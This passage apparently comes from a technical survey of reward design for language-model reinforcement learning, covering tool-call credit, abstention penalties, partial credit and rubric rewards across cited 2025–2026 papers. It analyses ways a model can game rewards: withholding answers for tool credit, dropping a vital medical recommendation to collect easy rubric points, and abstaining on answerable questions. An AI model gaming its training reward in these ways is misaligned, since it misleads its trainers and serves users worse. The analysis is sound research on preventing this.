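The models in *TACO* answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. To measure whether a tool call helped, the method has the model give a short answer before the call and another after reasoning about the result. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The credit for the call is the second score minus the first.

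The paper's appendix correctly states the invariance theorem, with a terminal potential of zero, and notes that the credit has the form of a potential difference. But the paper offers the theorem as a "soundness argument", not as a guarantee for the complete method, because the method applies the credit to the whole response after group normalisation and the short answers only approximate the value of a state.

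That limit is necessary, because the credit includes only the middle part of the full sum. A full potential-based term would also reward the change from the prompt to the first short answer and subtract the second score at the end. Without those parts, two responses that both end correctly can get different totals:

| Answer before the tool | Answer after the tool | Credit in *TACO* | Full potential-based total (prompt potential 0) |
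|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | +2 | 0 |

The model writes the reasoning that leads to the first answer, so it can influence that answer's score. In principle, it could get more credit by withholding a correct answer until after the tool call, because this lowers only the first score and increases the difference between the two. The paper shows that writing the answer early gains no credit, since it raises both scores and leaves the difference unchanged, but this argument doesn't rule out withholding. Some indirect evidence suggests that withholding did not happen on a large scale. Average response length fell from about 720 to 640 tokens during training, and the finished model was faster than comparable tool-using models on all five benchmarks in the speed comparison.

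In an ablation, the researchers rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference. Accuracy during training rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to the model writing its answer early to collect reward for both short answers. Final accuracy on five benchmarks averaged 67.5%, compared with 72.0% for the full method.

### Added rewards without a claim of invariance

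Other researchers do not claim invariance and rely on measurement instead. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model writes reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, where a typical task is to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The paper states that these functions have no invariance guarantee because they omit the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still. It also warns that a bonus given at every step can favour long episodes.

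Without a guarantee, the researchers compare the shaped reward with success at the task. If the average reward exceeds 0.5 while the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the language model receives a warning and revises its reward function. On one version of the key-and-door task, success was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% with this procedure. But on a lava-avoidance task, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% of the time with a reward function written in one attempt. Results on that task varied a lot between runs, and the drop could have come from slower learning or from a changed optimum.

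Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, likewise disclaim invariance. They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. The model can ask about findings one at a time, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, before it chooses an action such as emergency treatment. The base reward is the value of that action minus the penalties for the questions. Because the simulator's rules are known, they could also compute the best strategy exactly.

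Their added reward gives credit for each question that reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the condition is certain and grows as more conditions remain plausible. If $H_0$ is the entropy at the start and $H_T$ the entropy when the model commits to an action, the credits sum to

$$\lambda\,(H_0 - H_T),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the credit. So each credit is a potential difference, with minus the entropy as the potential, but the terminal potential isn't zero. To make the term invariant, the trainer would have to add $\lambda H_T$ when the model commits. Every dialogue about a given case would then get the same $\lambda H_0$, however many questions the model had asked. As it stands, the credit rewards the model for ending up certain, even when the extra certainty doesn't improve the decision.

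The main experiment concerned patients with chest or abdominal pain. Murphy and Saenz trained models with and without the credit, using three random seeds for each, and scored them all on the base reward alone. The untrained model averaged 0.251. Models trained without the credit averaged 0.285 and those trained with it averaged 0.313, although the ranges across seeds overlap. The clearest difference was on the 35 cases of moderate severity. At least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score in 38% of these cases without the credit and 67% with it. The test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to show whether the credit made the model safer.

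A reward that isn't invariant seems to have produced better results on the original objective. The reason may be the number of questions the model asked. The best strategy asks about 3.9 per case, but the model trained on the base reward asked only 1.8, down from 2.5 before training. The base reward had a sensible optimum, but training moved the model away from it. Adding the credit partly offset this, though the model still asked only 2.1 questions.

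The size of that push depends on $\lambda$, as shown by a second task in which the model chose doses of a blood thinner. The best strategy averaged 2.77 questions. Murphy and Saenz estimate that a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33, so its credit is about $0.33\lambda$. Each row comes from a single training run.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Credit for a useful question (cost 0.03) | Questions asked | Average score on the base reward |
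|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the credit for a useful question just offsets the penalty for asking it, and the model asked about as many questions as the best strategy does. Its score was still lower than without the credit, so asking the right number of questions did not lead to better decisions. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the credit for a useful question is more than twice the penalty, even if the answer does not affect the dose. The model asked 4.10 questions per case, and its score on the base reward was the lowest of the four.

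## When does a category reward still leave the sparse objective's best policy in place?

A reward table that gives different categories different values would lead the model away from the best policy for some base reward, but not necessarily for the sparse reward. Whether a particular table keeps the sparse reward's best policy depends on the table's values and the policies available to the model.

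### When the model can always be right

Suppose every prompt has at least one correct response and the model may follow any policy at all. Let $P_k$ be the probability that its response to a prompt falls into category $k$, and let $r_k$ be the value of that category. If the table gives its highest value to correct answers alone, then

$$\sum_k P_k r_k \le r_{\text{correct}},$$

with equality only if the model is certain to answer correctly. The left side is the expected reward, so the best policy is to answer correctly every time. The other values make no difference. A table that gives 0.9 for an abstention has the same optimal policies as the sparse reward, and so does one that gives −100 for an error. These tables are policy-invariant in the full sense, at least for this problem.

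The word "alone" is necessary. If an abstention also earned 1, a model could collect the maximum by never answering anything.

### What the model can know

This result helps little when the model can't answer the question. A model that has never seen a person's date of birth can't follow the policy "Reply with the person's correct date of birth", so the useful comparison is between policies that rely only on information the model has. Two reward tables can have the same best policy when every policy is allowed but different best policies within this smaller class, as the sparse and three-value rewards do at *q* = 0.3.

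The model also needs information that distinguishes the prompts it is likely to answer correctly from the others. Suppose *q* is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, but the model has no information that separates them. Under the three-value reward, answering only the first prompt would earn 0.4 per prompt on average, but the model can't follow that policy because it has to treat both prompts alike. Answering both earns 0 on average, and so does abstaining on both. The choice therefore depends on the average *q* over the prompts that the model can't tell apart, which is 0.5 here.

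Training can enlarge the class of available policies. A model that sees the same questions many times may memorise the answers, and then every table that ranks "correct" highest has the same optimum on those questions. The available policies remain restricted on questions about facts the model never learned. A table can therefore leave the best policy unchanged on the training questions but change it on the questions that users ask.

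### The answering threshold

Let $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ be the values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Answering earns $q r_c + (1-q) r_w$ on average, and abstaining earns $r_a$. If a correct answer is worth more than a wrong one, answering is better when

$$q > t = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

The sparse reward has a threshold of (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0. The three-value reward has a threshold of (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so abstaining had the higher expected reward at 30% and answering did at 60%.

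Adding the same number to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves *t* unchanged. Any such table can therefore be rescaled so that a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. On this scale the three-value table becomes 1, 0.5 and 0, so saying "I don't know" is worth as much as an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

| Values (correct / abstain / wrong) | Threshold *t* | Best at *q* = 0 | Best at *q* = 0.02 | Best at *q* = 0.3 |
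|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 (sparse) | 0 | Either | Answer | Answer |
| 1 / −0.5 / 0 | −0.5 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 1 / 0.05 / 0 | 0.05 | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |
| 1 / 0 / −1 (three-value) | 0.5 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

If an abstention gets the same reward as an error, the table is a rescaled sparse reward and the optimal policies are identical. If it gets less, as in the second row, answering is best even when the model has no chance of being right. In both cases, the model answers whenever it has any chance of being right, so it loses no correct answers.

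A small reward for abstaining can also leave the sparse optimum in place. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the best policy answers whenever *q*, the chance of a correct answer, is above 0.05. If every prompt in the data has a *q* of either 0 or more than 0.05, this policy is also optimal under the sparse reward, because it answers every prompt the model could get right. But on a prompt with *q* = 0.02, it would abstain and give up a 2% chance of a correct answer.

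Verifying that the data contain no such prompts is hard. A blind guess at the day and month of someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so *q* is about 0.003, not 0. A prompt with no successes in 64 attempts may still have a *q* between 0 and 0.05, since a model with *q* = 0.03 produces 64 wrong answers in a row about 14% of the time. The problem can also arise when the model can't tell two prompts apart. If one has *q* = 0.06 and the other *q* = 0, their average is 0.03, and the best policy abstains on both.

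### Breaking ties

When *q* = 0, answering and abstaining both earn 0 under the sparse reward, so every policy is optimal on that prompt. This case includes questions with no correct answer, such as those with a false premise. Even a tiny reward for abstaining breaks the tie in favor of abstaining, and it doesn't reduce correctness because the model had no chance of being right.

The new optimal policies are only some of the old ones, so strictly speaking this is not policy invariance. It is enough for a designer who only wants to keep the model's accuracy, because any new optimum that training finds is also an optimum of the sparse reward. The excluded policies are those that make confident errors when the model has no chance of being right.

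The opposite relation is riskier. If a table gives full reward to something other than a correct answer, all the old optimal policies may remain optimal while new ones join them, and nothing then steers training towards the old ones.

### How much correctness can a small addition cost?

If a designer adds between 0 and *D* to the sparse reward for each response, the new best policy's expected correctness is at most *D* below that of the sparse objective's best policy.

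To prove this, let $C(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ answers correctly, averaged over prompts, and let $B(\pi)$ be the average addition it earns. Let $\pi^*$ be the best available policy under the sparse reward and $\pi'$ the best under the new one. Since $\pi'$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ under the new reward,

$$C(\pi') + B(\pi') \ge C(\pi^*) + B(\pi^*).$$

Rearranging gives

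$$C(\pi^*) - C(\pi') \le B(\pi') - B(\pi^*) \le D,$$

because $B(\pi')$ is at most *D* and $B(\pi^*)$ is at least 0. The proof assumes only that both policies belong to the class under consideration, so the bound holds for a model with limited knowledge too. If training stops short of the optimum by some amount $\varepsilon$ of the new reward, the loss is at most $D + \varepsilon$.

For the three-value table, the addition is −1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Its range is 1, so the bound on the loss is also 1, which is uninformative because the loss is in a probability. Rescaling the values to 1, 0.5 and 0 lowers the bound to 0.5, since only an abstention then gets an addition, of 0.5. A model with *q* = 0.49 on every prompt comes close to that limit, because its best policy under the rescaled table is never to answer.

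The bound also implies that if the best reply to each prompt is more likely to be correct than every alternative by more than *D*, no addition can close the gap, so any policy that is optimal under the category reward was already optimal under the sparse objective. The table of 1, 0.05 and 0 meets this condition when no prompt has a *q* greater than 0 but at most 0.05.

### Credit for near misses and for style

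The same reasoning applies to grades within the wrong answers and within the correct ones. Suppose a model can solve a numerical problem in two ways. An exact method gives the correct answer half the time and nonsense otherwise. A rougher method is correct 40% of the time and otherwise gives a near miss. Under the sparse reward, the exact method is better, averaging 0.50 against 0.40. If a near miss earns 0.3, the rougher method averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 and becomes the better choice.

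A style bonus for correct answers can also change which policy is best, as it did with the tidy and messy methods earlier. If a correct answer earns 1 and an elegant one earns an extra 0.2, an elegant method that is correct 80% of the time earns an average of 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, more than the 0.9 earned by a plain method that is correct 90% of the time.

Since each of these additions applies only to wrong answers or only to correct ones, the limits are somewhat tighter than *D*. If only wrong answers earn extra, a policy with correctness *C* earns at most $C + D(1-C)$. To match a best correctness of $C^*$ under the sparse reward, it needs

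$$C \ge \frac{C^* - D}{1 - D}.$$

With near-miss credit of 0.3, accuracy could therefore fall from 50% to about 29% at worst. If only correct answers earn extra reward, the condition is $C \ge C^*/(1+D)$, so the style bonus could reduce accuracy from 90% to no lower than 75%.

These are worst cases. An added reward changes the best policy only if the model has to give up some correctness to earn it. If the most accurate method also produces the best near misses or the best style, the added reward increases its advantage and the best policy stays the same.

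### Points for form in physics problems

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared binary and graded rewards on physics problems with diagrams, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,268 problems. The binary reward was the ordinary sparse reward. The graded reward added 0.1 for putting the final answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.2 for a well-formed fraction somewhere in the working. It subtracted 0.25 for violating the conservation of energy or momentum and capped the total at 1.

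These points measure an answer's form more than its closeness to the right answer. In Yang's worked example, the correct answer is 19.6 newtons. A response that gave 19.8 after an arithmetic slip earned 0.25, while one that gave 42.0, with units and a fraction, earned 0.45.

Yang found that the graded reward changed the order of 14.3% of pairs of responses to the same problem. In 87% of these pairs, both answers were wrong, and the binary reward treats them as equal. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.45 and a correct one earns at least 0.85, so the graded reward never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one.

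The table shows percent accuracy after 60 training steps on four benchmarks with open-ended questions. A language model judged the answers. The last column is the standard deviation over three runs with the binary reward.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Binary reward | Graded reward | Variation between binary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 6.4 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 1.5 |
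| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 3.6 |

The comparison uses one run per reward. The largest gap, on PhysReason, is the least reliable because binary-reward runs vary so much on that benchmark. The gaps on the two olympiad benchmarks are large compared with the variation between binary runs, so they are better evidence that the graded reward did worse.

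The graded reward probably kept the sparse objective's optimum, even though it did worse. Boxing an answer and writing units shouldn't make the answer less likely to be correct. A model that always gets full points for form and avoids the penalty earns $C + 0.45(1-C) = 0.45 + 0.55C$, which still rises with its accuracy *C*. In theory, then, the best policy is the most accurate one, with good formatting. Yang attributes the worse result to the updates, because the graded reward uses part of the training signal to rank wrong answers by their formatting. If that is right, a reward can keep the sparse optimum and still train a worse model.

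### Halving the credit for imperfect answers

*ULTRALOGIC* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit that does measure closeness to the right answer in logic puzzles. Many of the puzzles have answers with several parts, and a response earned a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the answer it got right. In preliminary experiments, models trained on this score often stopped improving while their answers were only partly correct. The researchers suspected that this happened because partly correct answers already earned credit.

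To remedy this, they subtracted 1 from the score of every imperfect answer. A perfect answer still earns 1, but an answer scoring 0.9 now earns −0.1 and one scoring 0.2 earns −0.8. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each reward on 10,000 easy puzzles of 50 types and tested it on other reasoning benchmarks, with scores given as percentages.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Binary | Graded, 0 to 1 | Graded, negative if imperfect |
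|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 47.1 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| BBH | 88.2 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| BBEH | 29.2 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 32.5 |
| ARC-AGI | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

When every answer in a group is imperfect, the remedy subtracts 1 from all their rewards, and GRPO cancels this shift when it subtracts the group mean. The least flawed answer still counts as above average and gets the same advantage as it did under ordinary partial credit, so the update still reinforces it. This contradicts the explanation given by Liu and colleagues, who consider this reinforcement the trap in ordinary partial credit and credit the negative values themselves with avoiding it.

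The difference appears only when a group contains a perfect answer. For example, a group with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 has a mean of 0.7, so the 0.9 answer is above average and the update makes it more likely. After the change, the rewards are 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.6, with a mean of −0.05. The 0.9 answer is then slightly below average, so the update makes it less likely.

Rescaling the rewards shows how the remedy affects the optimum. Adding 1 to every reward gives 2 for a perfect answer and the original score for an imperfect one. Dividing by 2 then gives 1 and half the original score, respectively. So, apart from a small format bonus that the rewards share, the remedy is the same as halving all partial credit. This lowers the largest possible addition *D* from nearly 1 to nearly 0.5.

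In the earlier example with the two methods, halving the near-miss credit from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the rougher method's reward to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.49, so the exact method, at 0.50, is best again. But halving isn't always enough. A method that is correct only 10% of the time and otherwise scores 0.9 before halving would still earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, more than the exact method.

The results fit the view that too much partial credit leads the model away from perfect answers, but they don't establish it. The comparison gives one score for each reward and benchmark, with no measure of variation between training runs. The benchmarks also differ from the training puzzles, so the scores don't directly measure how often each model gave only a partly correct answer to a puzzle. The graded reward that did badly on AIME 2024 did about as well as the binary reward on three other benchmarks.

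### When partial credit does little harm

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, found almost no overall difference between binary and partial credit. They trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine and a Python interpreter. One version received a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The other received the token-level F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the reference. They changed nothing else and judged both versions by whether their answers matched the reference.

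Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.0% with the binary reward and 48.2% with partial credit, but the effect varied by benchmark. Partial credit raised accuracy from 40.4% to 41.6% on HotpotQA and from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several searches. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K and FinQA, where the answers are numbers.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a numerical answer can overlap heavily with the reference and still be wrong because of one digit or sign. If the reference is "14.2 million", the answer "14.3 million" shares one of two words and earns 0.5. With names, a partial match more often means the model has found the right person or place. "Curie" earns 0.67 when the reference is "Marie Curie", and the search that led to it would usually support the full name too. So pursuing partial credit loses little correctness on such questions, even though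 the bound allows a large loss.

### Full reward for passing some of the tests

In programming, the natural form of partial credit is the share of tests that a program passes. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests would earn 0.95, even though it counts as a failure under the sparse reward. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied a related reward that gave a program 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a chosen limit, and 0 otherwise. A slow program can pass the short tests and run out of time on the long ones, so a low limit gives full reward to some programs that fail the full test set.

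If the model could write any program, a fast and correct one would be optimal under every version of this reward. With a low limit, slow programs would be optimal too, so the set of optimal policies grows. If the model's ability is limited, the best policy under the strict reward may not be optimal under the loose one. Suppose a simple, slow program passes the short tests 90% of the time but never the long ones, while a cleverer program passes all the tests 40% of the time. The cleverer program then has the higher expected reward under the strict version (0.4 against 0), but the slow program does under the loose version (0.9 against 0.4).

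Zheng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with several limits and then evaluated them all on the full set of tests. On hard problems, the models trained with loose rewards wrote more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit. Many of these programs were correct but slow, since 16% to 40% of the submissions that had exceeded a limit passed every test when given a hundred times as much time. The models trained with strict rewards had fewer of these failures but gave more wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

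Two problems show how the gains and losses offset each other. In the first, the program must compute where a set of falling bars comes to rest. The model trained with the loose reward abandoned a fast method for a direct simulation, which passed every test in all five attempts. The model trained with the strict reward kept revising the fast method and failed all five. In the second, the program must find the largest palindrome of a given length that is divisible by a given number. The loose-reward model submitted slow programs that timed out every time, while the strict-reward model found a fast solution in one of five attempts.

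So a reward that gives full credit for some failures changed how the models failed without clearly reducing how often they succeeded. This may be partly because slow programs sometimes pass the full set of tests, which makes the trade-off milder than in the 90% and 40% example.

### When easy points outweigh the one that matters

Medical advice has no single correct final answer, but there is often one decision that has to be right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a reward that adds up points for many criteria, including whether that decision is right. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted share of criteria that its answers met. Its score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set, which practising clinicians had written to check whether the advice was appropriate, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model judged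 both, but two judges from different model families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when given no criteria.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than rewording an answer did. A model can therefore increase its reward by leaving out that recommendation and naming another item.

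In the earlier example of a cautious answer that always meets 17 of 18 criteria, partial credit looked like the better objective because we assumed the missing criterion was minor. If that criterion is the advice to call an ambulance, the pass/fail reward is closer to what a doctor would want.

A designer can compromise between pass/fail and a simple sum by grouping the criteria and giving points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and the score on the ordinary criteria to 35.0. Appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and easy points in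 one group could still make up for a failure in another.

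## What does a reward for abstaining make optimal?

Many reward tables give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, where λ is the size of the penalty. By the general threshold formula, answering is then optimal when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

and abstaining is optimal when *q* is lower. At λ = 0 this is the sparse reward, and at λ = 1 it is the three-value table. A prompt exactly at the threshold has odds of λ to 1 of a correct answer. So a designer who sets λ = 4 accepts the loss of up to four correct answers for each error avoided.

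### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this rule for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost of 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. The best policy is to reject when the most probable class has a probability of 1 − *c* or less, and otherwise to choose that class. Rescaling the rewards 1, 0 and −λ to this form gives *c* = 1/(1 + λ), so 1 − *c* is the threshold above. At λ = 4, *c* is 1/5, and an answer needs more than an 80% chance of being right.

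A system can follow the rule without knowing the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. A language model therefore only has to determine whether *q* is above the threshold. But if it estimates *q* as 0.9 when *q* is really 0.6, it will answer at λ = 4 and receive an average reward of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1.0. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

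### Three prompts and three penalties

Suppose a model gets three prompts, with *q* = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and can tell them apart. The table shows the best policy for three values of λ.

| λ | Threshold | Prompts answered | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All three | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

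The expected number of correct answers is also the expected total under the sparse reward. Accuracy among answered prompts rises from 60% to 90%, but the expected sparse reward falls by half. A paper that reported only accuracy among answered prompts would hide this loss.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error actually does. If one error cancels out four correct answers, answering everything scores 1.8 − 4 × 1.2 = −3.0, while answering only the first prompt scores 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. If errors do no harm, the scores are 1.8 and 0.9, and the cautious policy is worse.

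### From knowledge graphs to language models

The three-value reward for question answering goes back at least to Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*. Their agent answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts. They added a "no answer" option for questions the graph couldn't answer. They report that an agent rewarded equally for a correct answer and for "no answer" learned to always choose "no answer". That policy is optimal if "no answer" always earns the full reward. They therefore made the reward positive for a correct answer, neutral for "no answer" and negative for an error.

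Wei and colleagues applied this idea to language models, using GRPO to train Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. Their binary baseline gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. This is a rescaled sparse reward, so comparing it with the three-value reward isolates the effect of changing the objective. The table gives average percentages over the four question sets, first for the binary reward and then for the three-value reward. The abstention shares are 100% minus the shares of correct and wrong answers.

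| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 52.2 → 44.4 | 47.7 → 18.8 | 0.1 → 36.8 |
| Llama, without documents | 36.7 → 31.0 | 63.3 → 20.5 | 0 → 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9 → 37.6 | 50.1 → 14.6 | 2.0 → 47.8 |
| Qwen, without documents | 28.6 → 18.6 | 70.6 → 12.9 | 0.8 → 68.5 |

Both changes go in the direction that the written optimum predicts. Training with the binary reward almost eliminated abstention, while training with the three-value reward replaced some correct answers and many more wrong ones with abstentions. For Llama with documents, abstentions replaced 7.8 points of correct answers and 28.9 points of wrong ones, so about 21% of the replaced answers would have been correct. For Qwen without documents, about 15% would have been. Both percentages are well below 50%, as they should be at a threshold of 0.5, but because they are averages,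 some abstentions may still have been on prompts with *q* of 0.5 or more.

Training with the three-value reward did not always reduce accuracy. Llama with documents answered 37.7% of questions correctly before training and 44.4% after, but Qwen without documents fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

### Does the threshold move as predicted?

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with three rewards for abstaining, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. These are the results on CRAG with documents, in percent.

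| Value of an abstention | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

If each model followed its optimum exactly and they all knew the same facts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would add abstentions only on prompts with *q* between 0.5 and 0.75. Correct answers would then drop by 50 to 75 for every 100 new abstentions. The actual drop was 63 (6.1 points out of 9.7). Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 should reduce correct answers by 25 to 50 per 100 new abstentions, but the actual drop was only 13. The model trained with −0.5 was apparently still answering many prompts on which abstaining had the higher expected value under its own reward. These are separate training runs, so some of the difference may be noise.

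Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention because the model trained with it had the highest truthfulness score, but that score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth 0.5 to users, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. The experiment supports matching the training reward to the intended objective more than it supports any one value. Even that support is incomplete, because when an abstention counts as −0.5, the model trained with 0 scores 25.2 and the model trained with −0.5 scores only 23.1.

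### Larger penalties for errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) instead varied the penalty for an error, λ. They call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. Two thirds of the puzzles were easy and one third were hard.

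With λ = 0, the binary baseline, the model almost never abstained and got about 85% of the test puzzles right and 15% wrong. With λ = 1, 77.5% of responses were correct, 19.5% were abstentions and 3% were wrong or badly formatted. Models with λ between 1 and 5 abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, so the training taught them to abstain selectively.

Every model was also scored under every penalty. The model trained with λ = 5 scored 0.659 with no penalty for errors and 0.547 with a penalty of 20, which implies that it was wrong on about 0.6% of puzzles. The λ = 0 model, which never abstains, scored 0.837 and −2.36, which implies 16%. The λ = 5 model therefore had about 18 percentage points fewer correct answers and 15 points fewer errors. It scores higher only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.15 times the reward for a correct answer. At a penalty of 1,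 the λ = 0 model is slightly ahead, by 0.68 to 0.65.

The experiments used rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, but subtracted another 0.5λ for badly formatted responses, including any that ran past 4,096 tokens. About 40% of responses ran past that limit at the start of training. If 40% of attempts run too long and abstentions never do, the threshold at λ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This effect faded quickly, because within 100 steps fewer than 1% of responses were too long. That drop means the penalty also taught the model to write less.

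Stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect on models without this training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that "I don't know" would score 0 and that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100 points, a model that is wrong 10% of the time should abstain on every question unless it can tell which of its answers are almost certainly right.

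Some of the correct answers lost to abstention can be recovered after training. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 model the same question again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times in total. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and errors stayed below 8%. The λ = 0 model reached 88% with a majority vote over repeated attempts. An abstention can therefore be worth more than 0 to a user who has something else to try. The evidence comes from one small model on puzzles with a definite answer, so it may not carry over to factual questions, where another attempt helps little if the model hasn't learned the fact.

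### Rewards that vary by prompt

In these tables, an abstention has the same value on every prompt. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that a fixed value treats all questions as equally difficult. They use the other responses in the GRPO group to measure difficulty. Let $\hat p$ be the share of correct answers among the responses that attempt one. They derive a value for an abstention of

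$$1 - 2\hat p,$$

which is 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. The rewards for correct and wrong answers remain +1 and −1.

This formula doesn't move the threshold. Answering earns $2q - 1$ on average, and if $\hat p$ equals *q*, abstaining earns $1 - 2q$. Answering is then better when $2q - 1 > 1 - 2q$, which again means *q* > 0.5. Only the size of the incentive changes, as the three prompts show.

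| *q* | Average reward for answering | Abstention in *TIAR* | Advantage of answering, abstention fixed at 0 | Advantage of answering, *TIAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Pan and colleagues derive their formula as the loss that an abstention avoids minus the gain it forgoes. That difference is already the amount by which abstaining beats answering when an abstention earns 0, so adding it to the reward counts it twice and doubles the gap between abstaining and answering on every prompt. The original three-value table already distinguishes hard questions from easy ones, because a single threshold separates them.

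A designer can only move the threshold by changing the relative cost of errors. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* lets the cost of rejecting vary by input, and Chow's rule then applies to each input with its own cost. A question about a drug dose might have λ = 99 and a threshold of 0.99, while a question about a film might have λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. This is still an ordinary fixed reward, since it depends only on the prompt and the response.

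The abstention reward in *TIAR* also depends on how often the model's other attempts succeed, so the same "I don't know" to the same prompt can earn 0.5 early in training and −0.5 later. The classic theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares policies under the same reward function, and here the reward function depends on the policy. Versions of the theorem that allow a changing potential don't cover it either, because the trainer never subtracts the abstention reward after adding it.

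The difference can create strange optima. Suppose the model abstains on a prompt with probability *a*, and its attempts succeed with probability *p*. Its average reward is

$$(1-a)(2p-1) + a(1-2p) = (1-2a)(2p-1).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always answers correctly (*a* = 0, *p* = 1), but it also approaches 1 when the model nearly always abstains and its rare attempts all fail. Under the fixed table, that policy would earn about 0. Training doesn't push directly towards it, because GRPO treats each reward as a given number and a wrong attempt still gets −1. But a proof that the reward has the right optimum would have to rule out such policies.

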